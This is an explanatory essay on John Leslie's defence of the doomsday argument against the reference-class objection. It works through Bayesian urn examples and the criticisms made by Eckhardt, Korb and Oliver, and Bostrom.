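# John Leslie's defence of the doomsday argument against the reference-class objection

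## The doomsday argument and the question of whom to count

The doomsday argument is probabilistic reasoning about how long the human race will last. It starts from birth rank, a person's place in the order of all human births. Most writers estimate that roughly 60 billion humans have lived so far, so anyone alive today has a birth rank of about 60 billion. That rank is extraordinarily early if humanity goes on to fill the galaxy, but ordinary if humanity dies out within a few centuries. According to the argument, this rank is therefore evidence that the total number of humans will be small, and anyone who has estimated the danger of extinction from evidence about wars, plagues and asteroids should raise the estimate.

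Critics have long objected that the doomsday argument's result depends on whom one counts. One could count only humans or all thinking beings, and could include or exclude intelligent machines that succeed us. John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph and the argument's most prolific defender, replied in *The End of the World* (1996) that the choice is largely free and that this freedom does not harm the argument. Philosophers and physicists have debated his reply ever since.

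The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it, and Leslie published the first account in 1989, according to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* recounts that Leslie had to work "only from rumours" of Carter's reasoning. The Princeton astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993.

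Leslie thought the doomsday argument showed that extinction was more probable than people had supposed, but not that it was near. In *The end is nigh*, an article for Times Higher Education, Leslie (1996) reported that he had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, a "guesstimate" based on a survey of nuclear and biological weapons, ozone loss, runaway greenhouse warming and more exotic dangers. After taking the doomsday argument into account, he raised the estimate to 40%. He also thought people could lower this figure by reducing the dangers.

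The doomsday argument concerns the total number of births, and a small total does not have to mean a catastrophe. A shrinking population can last a long time without adding many births. Carter (2007), in *Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning*, offers a gentle, controlled decline in population as the alternative to a sudden end.

### The urn and the calculation

The doomsday argument is usually modelled as a draw from an urn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, describes two urns, one holding ten balls and the other a million, with the balls in each numbered from 1 upwards. A player who does not know which urn is which takes a ball at random from the one on the left and gets number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one. If the player began with even odds, Bayes'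 theorem (the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence) now gives a probability of 99.999% that the left-hand urn holds ten balls.

The odds change because ball 7 was a hundred thousand times more likely to be drawn from the small urn than from the large one. Ball 2 or ball 10 would have had the same effect. Any particular ball is an improbable draw from a large urn, so that improbability alone does not change the odds. A ball numbered 11 or higher would have proved that the urn was the large one.

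For the human case, Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, works with two hypotheses and pretends for simplicity that there are no others. Either 200 billion humans will have lived in total, or 200 trillion will. Each hypothesis needs a prior, the probability one gives it on ordinary evidence about risks before taking birth rank into account. Suppose the priors are 5% for the small total and 95% for the large one. On the small total, the chance of having any particular birth rank, such as the 60 billionth, is 1 in 200 billion. On the large total it is 1 in 200 trillion. Bayes' theorem then gives:

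P(small total, given the rank) = (0.05 ÷ 200 billion) / (0.05 ÷ 200 billion + 0.95 ÷ 200 trillion) ≈ 0.98

The same sum is easier to follow in odds, which start at 1 to 19 for the small total. The observed rank is a thousand times more probable on the small total, so the odds become 1,000 to 19, or a probability of about 98%. This rise is the doomsday shift. The exact rank of 60 billion does not affect the result, as long as the rank is low enough to be possible on both hypotheses. A rank of 300 billion would have ruled out the small total.

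The answer depends heavily on the prior. If the small and large totals start out equally likely, the probability of the small total rises to 1,000 in 1,001. If the small total starts at one in a thousand, it rises to about 50%, and if it starts at one in a hundred thousand, it rises to only 1%. Someone who starts out confident enough of a long future can therefore accept the calculation and remain confident.

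Leslie's own move from 5% to 40% raises the odds from 1:19 to 2:3, a factor of about 13, compared with 1,000 in the textbook case. In the Times Higher article, he wrote that roughly one in ten of all humans so far are alive now, whereas after many more centuries of survival the share might be one in 10,000. That contrast would also support a large factor, and he gave no calculation there for the 40%. His factor is probably smaller because he thinks the argument is weaker if the world is indeterministic, since nothing would then yet fix how many humans there will be. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) speaks of accepting the argument in "a weakened form" for that reason.

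### Where the likelihoods come from

In the urn example, the likelihoods of one in ten and one in a million come from a physical random draw, but nobody drew the people now alive from a pool of all humans past and future. The central complaint of *Apocalypse not just now*, a review of Leslie's book in the London Review of Books, is that no method of selection has given, or could give, every human who will ever live an equal chance of being picked.

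Defenders of the argument replace the random draw with a rule of reasoning. Leslie stated it loosely, as a preference for thinking of one's own position as "fairly typical rather than highly untypical" when one has no evidence to the contrary. Bostrom's more exact version is the self-sampling assumption (SSA): one should reason as if one were a random member of one's reference class, the set of beings from which one imagines the draw. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, state the part that the doomsday argument needs, which is that in a history of N people an observer has a 1/N chance of occupying each position.

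Leslie's Times Higher article supports this rule with a simple example. Suppose the universe will produce 100,000 technological civilisations of about the same size. One of them has to be the earliest, but if everybody in all of them believed they lived in the earliest, only about one person in 100,000 would be right. Bostrom's *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* starts with a similar example, in which a hundred people sit in a hundred cubicles, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. If everyone bets on the colour of their own cubicle at the odds SSA recommends, 90% of them win, compared with about half if everyone guesses by tossing a coin.

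In the primer's next case, the number of people is itself uncertain. The cubicles are numbered 1 to 100, and a fair coin decides whether all of them are occupied or only the first ten. A person who opens the door and sees the number 7 should, by SSA, raise the probability of the ten-person outcome from 50% to about 91%. Only one of the two possible groups exists, which makes this case much closer to the human predicament than the coloured cubicles are, and more open to dispute.

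Bostrom's 1996 paper also adopts Leslie's argument from consistency. In it, someone in an isolation chamber does not know their birth rank and thinks a small and a large total equally probable. If they learned that their rank was too high for the small total, they would be certain of the large one. Learning that their rank is low enough for either must therefore make the small total more probable, since their beliefs would be incoherent if learning about their rank could lower its probability but never raise it. The argument is weakest in assuming that the two totals start out equally probable. Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's own existence already favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, and this exactly cancels the shift.

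Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, derives the likelihood from SSA with all humans as the reference class. If n humans will ever live, the probability of having birth rank r is 1/n when n is at least r, and zero otherwise. Here n is both the size of the population the hypotheses concern and the size of the reference class, but it belongs in the denominator only as the size of the reference class. This distinction is easy to miss when both groups are "all humans". When the groups differ, the likelihood must use the size of the reference class, so one has to specify what that class is.

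### The reference-class objection

Carter never defined the reference class precisely. In *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, Carter (2004) spreads probability evenly over all observers "sufficiently comparable with ourselves", which he means to include extraterrestrials of similar intellect. He briefly asks whether a child who dies in infancy should count as much as the physicist Paul Dirac, but considers such refinements unimportant for the rough applications in the literature.

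Critics found the looseness more troubling, even for the word "human". Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) point out in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that the transition from ape to human was long and had no clear boundary, so birth rank depends on where in it one starts to count. Neal asks whether extinct species of the genus *Homo* and the other great apes belong in the class. If apes are included because of their intelligence, he notes, then the odds of colonising the galaxy depend on the latest research into whether apes can learn language.

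Vagueness about which past beings to count changes the standard calculation only slightly, though. Suppose we count another 100 billion ancestral beings. They have already lived on either hypothesis, so both totals grow by the same amount. The ratio between the totals falls from 1,000 to about 670, and the posterior probability of the smaller total falls from 98% to 97%. Neal thinks a change of reference class could easily alter the resulting probabilities by a factor of ten. Cutting the ratio that much in this example would require counting about 1.8 trillion extra beings, and the smaller total would still have a probability of 84%.

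The future boundary of "human" matters far more than the past one. Humans may change into something else, or leave the world to computers, which the roboticist Hans Moravec called our "mind children". A forecast that "humans" will be few could therefore come true through a massacre or through a change of body that everyone welcomed. Bostrom judged this vagueness so extensive that, without a sharper definition, the argument's conclusion would lose much of its practical importance even if it followed from its premises.

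So far the objection is that the conclusion is unclear. It becomes more serious when two clearly defined classes give different answers to the same question. Suppose, with the same 5% and 95% priors, that the large total would consist of 200 billion biological humans followed by 199.8 trillion thinking machines, and the small total of the humans alone. The question is whether the machines will ever exist. If they belong to the reference class, the probability of an early end rises to 98%, as before. If they do not, the class has 200 billion members on both hypotheses, so the likelihoods are equal and the probability stays at 5%. Only the choice of class differs between the two cases; the evidence and priors are the same. Neal raises the same difficulty by imagining descendants who colonise the galaxy only after putting computers in their brains. If the implants exclude them from the class,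 the argument may no longer count against colonisation.

Other choices of class produce other answers:

- **All intelligent beings, aliens included.** If there are many extraterrestrial civilisations, the primer notes, a second shift appears and exactly cancels the first. One is more likely to belong to a populous species to begin with. Neal adds that some of the pessimism survives if one is unsure whether intelligent species in general last long.
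- **Intellectual communities instead of individuals.** Modern communications have left the world with one such community where there used to be many. A collapse of civilisation would bring back the many, while a galactic civilisation would probably stay in touch with itself. On this count, Neal argues, the doomsday reasoning favours colonising the galaxy.
- **Only people born on one's own birthday or later.** Everyone is then among the very first members of their class, and the argument seems to forecast extinction almost at once. Bostrom's 2002 chapter uses the case to ask how far a free choice of class can go before it ends in absurdity.

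Writers still usually introduce the problem with this divergence. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) and Brewer and colleagues both describe how different boundaries can lead to different conclusions, but then argue that the conflict is only apparent.

Some critics conclude that the argument itself is at fault. In 1996 Bostrom only suspected that trouble over the reference class might be a sign of a deeper problem. Ten years later, Neal called the doomsday argument absurd, mainly because its answer depends on an arbitrary choice of whom to count. Many statisticians accept that people with different priors reach different conclusions from the same evidence, but Neal's objection is that a prior expresses a belief about the world, while a decision about whether to count descendants with brain implants does not. If that decision expresses anything, he says, it is an ethical judgement about who is one of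 us, which should not change anyone's estimate of whether those descendants will reach the stars.

In this form, the objection works only if two people with the same evidence and priors can give different answers to the same question merely because they classify beings differently. The thinking machines seem to be such a case. Leslie knew such cases would arise, and he was willing to let people count the machines or leave them out.

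## Leslie's defence, 1993 to 1996

Leslie first defended this freedom of choice in a 1993 exchange in the philosophy journal *Mind*. William Eckhardt, a futures trader who also wrote on probability, attacked the doomsday argument in "Probability Theory and the Doomsday Argument". Leslie answered in the same volume with a three-page note, "Doom and Probabilities", and set out his position at greater length in his 1996 book.

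Eckhardt objected more to the idea of a random draw than to the choice of reference class. The philosopher Paul Franceschi (2009), in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, finds two objections about sampling in Eckhardt's papers. The first is that people get their birth ranks in order as time passes, not at random, and the second is that nobody can draw at random from a population whose future members do not exist yet. Franceschi traces both objections to the 1993 paper, although he quotes them from Eckhardt's longer 1997 paper. He also lists the 1993 paper among discussions of the reference class, and reports that Leslie's reply to it already said one may choose the class more or less as one likes.

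### Birth ranks and random draws

Eckhardt replaced the urn with a machine he called the consecutive token dispenser. It releases either 50 or 100 numbered tokens, in order, one a minute. Someone who watches from the start will see token 7 come out in the seventh minute, however many tokens the machine holds. The probability of that observation is 1 whether there are 50 tokens or 100, so it doesn't change the odds. If births are like these tokens, we can infer roughly what the date is from a birth rank of 60 billion, but nothing about how many people are still to come.

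Franceschi replies that a number can arrive in order and still be random. He imagines a device that holds either 10 or 1,000 numbered balls, with even odds. It secretly picks one ball at random, then releases balls 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reaches the one it picked. If it stops at ball 5, the probability that it held only ten rises to 99%, just as in the ordinary urn. Eckhardt therefore needs to claim not only that births come in order, but also that nothing in human history corresponds to the secret pick. In an earlier draft of *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, Franceschi (2002) grants that we have no evidence of any such pick, though he thinks we cannot rule one out.

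The objection about unborn people is harder to answer. In Franceschi's model of it, an urn starts with ten numbered balls, a player draws number 5, and someone then adds 990 more balls if a coin has landed heads. The extra balls were not in the urn during the draw, so the chance of drawing number 5 was one in ten either way, and the player learns nothing about the final total.

This is close to Leslie's own reservation about an indeterministic world, which he had already called a "potentially much stronger" objection in his 1993 reply. Leslie (1997), in *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*, holds that even in such a world the argument can give us reason to doubt that a long future "is as good as determined". This limits the concession, because people who are almost certain that humanity will spread through the galaxy are treating the large total as nearly settled. They therefore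 cannot easily avoid the doomsday shift by saying that the future is open.

### Three people and five thousand

Leslie's main answer to the charge that nobody is a random draw is a thought experiment from *The End of the World*, which Bostrom quotes at length in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*. Experimenters plan to rear three people of one sex in one century and, many centuries later, 5,000 people of the other sex. You learn that you are one of these people and that you are female, but you do not know which centuries the plan specified. Leslie asks whether the large batch was female.

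Leslie says that if you are female, the large batch was almost certainly female. If all 5,003 people bet that the large batch is of their own sex, 5,000 of them win and three lose. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. A random member of the group has a 5,000 in 5,003 chance of being female if the large batch is female, and a 3 in 5,003 chance if it is male. If you reason as if you were a random member and start with even odds, learning that you are female raises the probability that the large batch is female to 99.94%.

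Leslie argues that it can be right to reason as if one were a random draw even when no draw took place. He anticipates a participant who objects that her genes are female, so she was bound to find herself female whatever the size of the batch, and that she has therefore learnt nothing. But if everyone reasoned like this and guessed by tossing a coin, about 2,500 of them would be wrong instead of three.

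The London Review of Books review of his book objects to this scoring method because the share of a population with some outcome need not match any individual's chance of it. A larger share of Floridians than Georgians could die each year even if Floridians had the lower death rate at every age, because Florida's population is older. But someone who relies on the overall death rate in that example ignores what they know about their own age. Leslie's participants know nothing about themselves beyond their sex and the plan, so the shares are the best guide they have. His experiment seems to refute the claim that one may never reason this way without a lottery.

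It gives less support to the doomsday argument itself, because the total is 5,003 whichever sex is in the majority, while in the doomsday argument the total is unknown. Suppose every human bets against being among the first 0.1% of all humans. Then 99.9% of them win whether the total is 200 billion or 200 trillion, the two hypotheses in the standard calculation. For someone with a birth rank of 60 billion, this amounts to a bet on the small total. But among the first 200 billion people, whose ranks fit both hypotheses, nearly all win if the total is small and all lose if it is large. We know that we are in this group, so we cannot decide how to bet by counting winners unless we already know which hypothesis is true.

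In 1996 Bostrom discussed, with reference to Leslie, a case where the total number of people varies. God tosses a coin once and creates ten people if it lands heads, or one person if it lands tails. You find that you exist. Leslie thinks you should still give heads a probability of one half, because only one of the two groups ever exists, and merely possible people never find that they exist. If God tossed the coin a thousand times, Leslie would agree that you probably came from a heads toss, since about ten in every eleven actual people would have. His answer to the single-toss case amounts to rejecting SIA, which he must do to preserve the doomsday shift.

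### The next few centuries

Leslie addressed the reference class in a section of the book headed "Just who should count as being human?" His first reply, as *The Doomsday Argument* quotes it, is that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on it". He argues that we can limit the question to humanity's chances over the next few centuries. He expects those centuries to be heavily populated if no disaster happens, and he sees little chance that by then anyone will have transferred human thought to machines in a way that leads people to call the machines human, so the people in question would be human by anybody's definition.

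That premise has held up only in part. In 2026, AI systems already do much intellectual work that only people could do in 1996, so it is hard to be confident that machines with human-like thought are centuries away. But people do not generally call these systems human.

Even if the premise is true, this reply supports only a modest shift in probability. People now have roughly 130 million children a year. Five centuries at that rate would add 65 billion births to the 60 billion so far, for a total of 125 billion. If humanity instead went extinct at once, the most extreme case, the total would stay at 60 billion. The observed birth rank is only about twice as probable with the smaller total, which raises a 5% prior for immediate extinction to about 10%.

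Leslie's move from 5% to 40% requires multiplying the odds by about 13. To get that factor from these five centuries alone, he would need about 700 billion births in them, nearly eleven times as many as the present rate would produce. Otherwise he has to count people who live later, whose status is the point in dispute.

### Red balls and green balls

Leslie's more general reply is that choosing a reference class is like choosing a question. An urn contains balls of several colours, and we want to know how many are red. *The Doomsday Argument* expands the analogy by arguing that we can decide whether a dark pink ball counts as red. We can ask about the red balls, or about everything from faint pink to dark purple, as long as we classify the ball we draw in the same way. Leslie's own example, which Franceschi quotes, is a red ball that we can treat "either just as a red ball or else as a red-or-green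 ball". Bayes' theorem works in both cases, though the priors differ.

For example, suppose an urn has one of three possible sets of contents, all equally likely at first. A player draws a ball at random from the whole urn and gets red ball number 5.

| Contents of the urn | Prior | Chance of drawing red ball 5 | Probability after the draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 red balls | 33.3% | 1 in 10 | 98.0% |
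| 10 red balls and 990 green ones | 33.3% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 red balls | 33.3% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% |

If we ask whether there are only ten red balls, the probability rises from 67% to 99%. If we ask whether there are only ten balls that are red or green, it rises from 33% to 98%. The answers differ because the questions differ, and we need not treat either question as the right one.

Leslie applied the same idea to our descendants. He wrote that, for the doomsday argument, "one's reference class might be made more or less what one liked". We could count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence as human. If we cared only about the future of two-armed humans, or of those about as intelligent as people today, we could leave the others out. In the table, the red balls would stand for people like us and the green balls for our much-altered descendants. The first row would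 then stand for extinction, the second for replacement by such descendants, and the third for a long future for people like us.

Leslie set loose limits on the choice of reference class. Franceschi's 2002 draft quotes his warning that widenings of the class "can easily be taken too far", and his remark that some ways of narrowing it "might perhaps seem inappropriate". Within those limits, he expected any class to produce a doomsday shift.

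The analogy works for the population asked about, but it does not show that we can choose the reference class as freely. The table's figures assume that the player could have drawn any ball in the urn. If the player could reach only the red ones, red ball 5 would have a one in ten chance of being drawn from either the mixed urn or the ten-ball urn, and the probability that there are no green balls would fall from 99% to about 50%. The question is the same in both cases, but the set of balls that the player might have drawn is different, and with a real urn we can find out what that set was.

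In the human case, the reference class takes the place of that set, and there was no draw to investigate. Counting or excluding three-armed descendants can therefore change the answer to the same question, as it does with thinking machines. Leslie moves from a free choice of question to a free choice of class without separating the two, a move Bostrom later rejected.

### People born this week or later

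Leslie accepted even a reference class of people born in the same week as oneself or later, which makes everyone extremely early in their own class. He denied that it leads to a frightening conclusion, "provided you adjust your prior probabilities accordingly". He credited the point to a suggestion from Carter.

The passage can be read as giving a sensible reason for adjusting the prior, though the adjustment may sound like choosing whatever number removes the problem. Leslie asks us to imagine being born already knowing human history and Bayesian methods. We would think it extremely improbable that the human race would end in that very week. This hypothesis is much more specific than extinction within five centuries, so its prior should be much lower. For example, a 5% risk over five centuries, spread evenly over about 26,000 weeks, is roughly two in a million per week.

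To test his claim, let the prior be one in a million, and let the only alternative be that the race lasts another century with a constant birth rate. If the race ends this week, the class consists of one week's births. If it lasts the century, the class consists of about 5,219 weeks' births. Being born in the first week is certain in the former case and has a probability of 1 in 5,219 in the latter. So:

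P(the race ends this week) = 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.999999 ÷ 5,219) ≈ 0.0052

The result is about 0.5%. Leslie is right that nobody who reasons this way should expect the race to end that week. But the figure is more than 5,000 times the prior, and it is less reassuring than it looks, because babies born in any later week could make the same calculation about their own week, with the same prior and the same result. If the danger were 0.5% every week, the human race would have only an even chance of lasting another two and a half years.

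The result also depends on the alternative being only a century. With the same prior of one in a million, longer futures give very different answers:

| If the race does not end this week, it lasts another | Probability that it ends this week |
| --- | --- |
| 100 years | 0.5% |
| 1,000 years | 5% |
| 10,000 years | 34% |
| 1 million years | 98% |

A low enough prior would reduce any of these figures. For the million-year future, the prior would have to be about one in ten billion to give the same 0.5% as before. But a prior should come from evidence about wars, plagues and asteroids, and that evidence does not change when we leave our ancestors out of the reference class.

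If the class includes all past humans as well, another century at the present birth rate raises the total from 60 billion to about 73 billion. One's birth rank is then 1.2 times as probable if the race ends this week as if it lasts another century, so the probability of its ending this week rises from the prior of one in a million to 1.2 in a million. With the same prior, the narrow class gave a probability more than 4,000 times as high.

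## Korb and Oliver, and Bostrom's criticism of Leslie, 1996 to 2002

Bostrom first criticised Leslie's treatment of the reference class in 1996, the year Leslie's book came out. In 1998 the computer scientists Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver attacked the whole argument in *A Refutation of the Doomsday Argument*, published in *Mind*. Although Bostrom disagreed with Leslie's way of defending the argument, he defended it against Korb and Oliver in the same journal in 1999. They replied in the same issue with *Comment on Nick Bostrom's 'the doomsday argument is alive and kicking'*. Bostrom completed his case against Leslie in *Anthropic Bias* in 2002, by which time he thought the doomsday argument itself failed.

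### The minutes of a life

Bostrom counts five objections in Korb and Oliver's article. Most have little to do with the choice of class. One, for example, is that a single observation is too small a sample, and another is that nobody is a random draw from the species, which Bostrom answers with Leslie's experiment of the three people and the five thousand. But one objection, which applies the doomsday argument to a single life, does depend on the choice of class. Bostrom traces the idea to an unpublished manuscript by the French mathematician Jean-Paul Delahaye.

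Korb and Oliver ask you to number the minutes of your life, starting with the first minute in which you knew that the argument might apply to your own life span. If you have just learned of the idea from their article, you are in minute 1 or soon after. They assume elsewhere that the argument supports a total of at most twice the observed rank, which implies that you should expect to die before you finish reading.

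Bostrom replies that this ignores the prior probability. Given your age, your health and the dangers around you, death in the next half-hour is extremely improbable, and it would still be improbable after a large probability shift.

That is true, but rough numbers show that it is not enough. Suppose the article takes 30 minutes to read and your risk of death is one in a thousand per year, or about one in 17.5 million per half-hour. Suppose also that the only alternative to dying in that half-hour is living another 40 years, or about 21 million minutes. Being in minute 1 is then about 700,000 times more probable if you die within the half-hour, which raises the probability of dying to nearly 4%. You would still expect to survive, but if that figure were right, about one reader in 26 would die before finishing the article.

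Bostrom thought that allowing even a modest shift here conceded too much, and he had two further replies. One was that Korb and Oliver assume, without defending the choice, a reference class made up only of moments at which somebody is aware of the doomsday argument. The class might instead include every conscious being, everyone who has some idea of their birth rank, or everyone who could understand the argument if somebody explained it. Bostrom admitted that the choice of class was an unsolved and serious problem for defenders of the argument.

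He also replies that the numbering leaves out everyone else's minutes. This breaks what he calls the no-outsider requirement, the rule that a calculation must not ignore anyone who belongs in the reference class.

### Small and large civilisations

Bostrom explains the requirement with a case about extraterrestrials. Suppose you know that there are a million small civilisations, each with 200 billion people over its whole history, and a million large ones, each with 200 trillion. Humanity is one of these civilisations, but you do not know whether it is small or large, and ordinary evidence makes the two equally probable.

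A random person from all these civilisations has about a one in a billion chance of belonging to any particular small one, and about one in a million for any particular large one. Finding that you are human is therefore a thousand times more probable if humanity is large, which moves the odds from even to 1,000 to 1 in favour of a large humanity. You then take into account that you are among the first 200 billion humans. This is certain if humanity is small and has a one in a thousand chance if it is large, so the odds return to even. The two factors of 1,000 cancel whatever prior you start with.

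If you had counted only humans, you would have used the factor for your early rank but not the one for being human, and you would be 99.9% sure that humanity was small. All the people in the example exist, so we can check which answer is better by counting how many of them would win a bet on it. Each of the two million civilisations has 200 billion people who are early in the relevant sense. Half of these people live in small civilisations, so if they all bet that their own civilisation is small, half of them lose.

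Bostrom had reached a similar result in 1996 by changing the story of God's coin toss. In his version, a thousand people exist whatever the result, and a single toss adds ten people if it lands heads or one if it lands tails. If you learn that the toss created you, heads becomes about ten times as probable as tails, because people created by the toss make up about 1% of the population after heads and only 0.1% after tails. According to Bostrom, the answer depends on how many people exist regardless of the result, whereas Leslie had thought it depended on whether God repeated the toss.

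When the example is the minutes of a life, the outsiders are other people's minutes, and we know roughly how long other people live. A random human minute is more likely to come from a long life than from a short one. This offsets how unlikely it is to be so early in a long life, so the 4% falls back to the ordinary risk of dying in half an hour.

The cancellation depends on knowing what fraction of civilisations are small, as Bostrom explains in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his 2002 book. Suppose we know only that either all civilisations are small or all are large. Everyone is early if they are all small, but only one person in a thousand is early if they are all large, so being early again favours the first possibility by the full factor of 1,000.

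Leslie argued against the no-outsider requirement in *The End of the World*. Bostrom suspected that this came from Leslie's views on the reference class, and the two positions are consistent. If we may define the class as humans only, we make no mistake by leaving extraterrestrials out. But in the case of the two million civilisations, that choice makes early people 99.9% confident in a bet that only half of them win.

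### Classes that are too wide or too narrow

Bostrom accepted Leslie's point that we can ask about any group we like, but he denied that we can regard ourselves as random members of every such group.

Some reference classes are too wide. In a simplified version of Bostrom's 1996 example, there will have been 100 billion humans and either 100 billion oaks or only 1,000. If you were a random member of the class of oaks and humans, you would have an even chance of being human if there were many oaks, and would almost certainly be human if there were few. Noticing that you are not a tree would therefore double the odds that oaks will be few. Bostrom's point is that you could not have turned out to be an oak. His original version uses a rank among oaks and humans together, and supposes that 50 billion oaks have already grown, which by itself would rule out a total of 1,000.

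Other groups are too narrow, and Bostrom thought this was true of people born on the same day as oneself or later. He compared using this class to a mistake about a washing machine that is equally likely to stop at any time within an hour of starting. A computer that can read the machine's hidden timer picks a random moment during the run, and you inspect the machine at that moment, two minutes and five seconds after the start. Such an early moment is evidence for a short run. But the computer chose from the whole run, so it would be wrong to reason that the moment came only five seconds into the period beginning at minute two and that this period must therefore be very short.

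The machine has about a 6% chance of stopping in the next 30 seconds if we calculate with the whole run, and about a 30% chance if we use only the period after minute two. Bostrom's rule of thumb is that people should not define the reference class in terms of themselves. *Apocalypse Now?* similarly warns against picking a recent landmark, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, after seeing how close we are to it.

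Bostrom returned to Leslie in his 2002 chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, which has a stranger reference class: everyone born either on your own birthday or after 2002. If births continued into 2003, you would quickly become one of the earliest members, so you would have to expect extinction within the first few months of that year, but more than three billion people have been born since.

Haemophiliacs are a more tempting reference class. A haemophiliac could estimate how many haemophiliacs there will ever be by counting those born so far and applying the usual calculation. Bostrom thinks this looks sensible only because we assume haemophiliacs will remain a constant share of humanity. He asks what happens if gene therapy might remove the condition long before humans die out.

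Suppose there will be 1.2 trillion humans in any case, one in 10,000 has had haemophilia so far, and a permanent cure will either arrive soon or never come. With a cure, there will be about 6 million haemophiliacs in total. Without one, there will be 120 million. A haemophiliac who takes haemophiliacs as the reference class will multiply the odds of a cure by 20, raising its probability from 50% to 95%. A doctor who has read the same clinical trials but does not have the condition has no reason to do this. If both use all humans as the class, neither changes the estimate, because the class has 1.2 trillion members with or without a cure.

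### People who know the structure of DNA

Leslie could reply that the haemophiliac has merely asked a question about haemophiliacs. Bostrom's next example is meant to block that reply. It concerns people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA. You are convinced that these people will die out exactly when the human species does, and on ordinary evidence you put the probability of this happening before 2100 at 25%. Because both groups would end at the same time, there is only one question, but you could still take either group as the reference class.

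Bostrom gives no totals for the two groups, but we can see the conflict by supplying some. Suppose that 120 billion humans will have lived if the species ends before 2100, and 1.2 trillion if it ends later. Of these, 10 billion will have known about DNA in the early case and 1 trillion in the late case. The prior odds of early extinction are 1 to 3.

| Reference class | Members if extinction is early | Members if extinction is late | Probability of early extinction |
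| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All humans | 120 billion | 1.2 trillion | 77% |
| People who know about DNA | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 97% |

With the same starting probability of 25%, using the class of all humans multiplies the odds by 10, and using the class of people who know about DNA multiplies them by 100. Bostrom concludes that no prior can remove the conflict, because any prior leads to incompatible predictions when combined with different classes. He had already argued in 1996 that a prior could compensate for at most one strength of shift. He says we can always find a number that produces the answer we want from Bayes' theorem, but that number would be arbitrary and not our prior.

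### Can we repair the priors?

On a better reading of Leslie's advice, we adjust the priors for the fact that we belong to the narrow class before we use that class. This works in the example. If extinction is early, 10 billion out of 120 billion humans know about DNA, or one in 12. If it is late, 1 trillion out of 1.2 trillion do, or ten in 12. Knowing about DNA is thus ten times more probable if extinction is late, so the odds of early extinction fall from 1:3 to 1:30. Using the class of people who know about DNA then multiplies these odds by 100, to 100:30. This is a probability of 77%, the same as for the class of all humans.

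This is no accident. If *n* humans will ever live and *k* of them know about DNA, then a random human has this probability of being one particular person who knows:

(*k* ÷ *n*) × (1 ÷ *k*) = 1 ÷ *n*

The size of the narrow class cancels out, so any narrow class that includes us gives the same answer. Bostrom is too harsh in calling the substituted numbers arbitrary in this case, because someone who knows they have heard of Crick and Watson but has not yet considered their birth rank should give odds of exactly 1:30.

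The same repair works for Leslie's example of people born this week or later. With a prior probability of one in a million that the human race ends this week, and survival for another century as the only alternative, using the narrow class raised that probability to 0.5%. But a person is about 4,300 times less likely to belong to that class if the race ends this week, because the class would then contain about 2.5 million of 60 billion humans, rather than 13 billion of 73 billion. Adjusting the prior for this lowers it to about one in 4.3 billion. Using the narrow class then raises it to 1.2 in a million, the same result as the class of all humans gave.

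Leslie asked only for an extremely low prior, and one in a million is already extremely low. We get to one in 4.3 billion only if we reason as though we were random members of the class of all humans, including past ones. The repair therefore relies on a wider class that we have already fixed, although Leslie's defence was supposed to show that we need not fix one.

The repair gives a different answer if we choose a different wider class. Suppose that 10.8 trillion thinking machines will also exist if human extinction is late, and none if it is early, and that none of the machines knows who discovered the structure of DNA. If we include them, people who know this are one in 12 of the wider class in both cases. Belonging to this group is then no evidence about when extinction will come, so the odds remain at 1:3, and the narrow class raises the probability of early extinction to 97%. Without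 the machines, the answer is 77%, although we have adjusted the prior correctly both times.

### The population asked about and the reference class

Another version of the urn shows why we have to distinguish the population we are asking about from the reference class. The urn holds 1,000 balls, and it is equally likely at first that 10 or 100 of them are red. The red balls are numbered separately, starting from 1. A player draws at random from the whole urn and gets red ball number 7.

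The chance of drawing that ball is 1 in 1,000 whether there are 10 red balls or 100, so drawing it does not change the odds, even though we asked only about the red balls. If the player had drawn only from the red balls, the chance would have been 1 in 10 with 10 red balls and 1 in 100 with 100, and the probability of there being only 10 would have risen to 91%.

We can also calculate in two steps. Drawing a red ball is ten times more probable if there are 100 of them than if there are 10. Getting number 7, given that the ball is red, is ten times more probable if there are 10. These factors cancel, as the factors of 1,000 did for the civilisations. The non-red balls are outsiders, and ignoring them produces a shift that the draw does not justify.

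Here the red balls correspond to the population asked about, and all 1,000 balls to the reference class. Leslie was right that it is legitimate to ask only about two-armed humans. But suppose the reference class also includes their three-armed descendants, and the total number of people is the same whether those descendants replace us soon or never appear. Then an early birth rank is no evidence that two-armed humans will soon be gone.

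Brewer and colleagues draw a similar distinction in an example about Alice, who knows she was born in Wales and wants to compare the populations of Wales and the United States. She can treat herself as a random person from those two countries, or from the United Kingdom and North America. The larger class gives evidence about Wales's share of a larger total, which she can split into the United Kingdom's share of that total and Wales's share of the United Kingdom. They conclude that the choice of class makes no substantive difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. The class of people who know about DNA is too small for a question about human extinction, since in the early case it excludes 110 billion of the 120 billion humans.

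Bostrom's objections rule out reference classes that include oaks and classes that people tailor to themselves. He also holds that a person at a given time cannot coherently use several classes for the same application of the argument. This still leaves a wide range of possible classes, from everyone who is conscious to only those who actually think about the doomsday argument.

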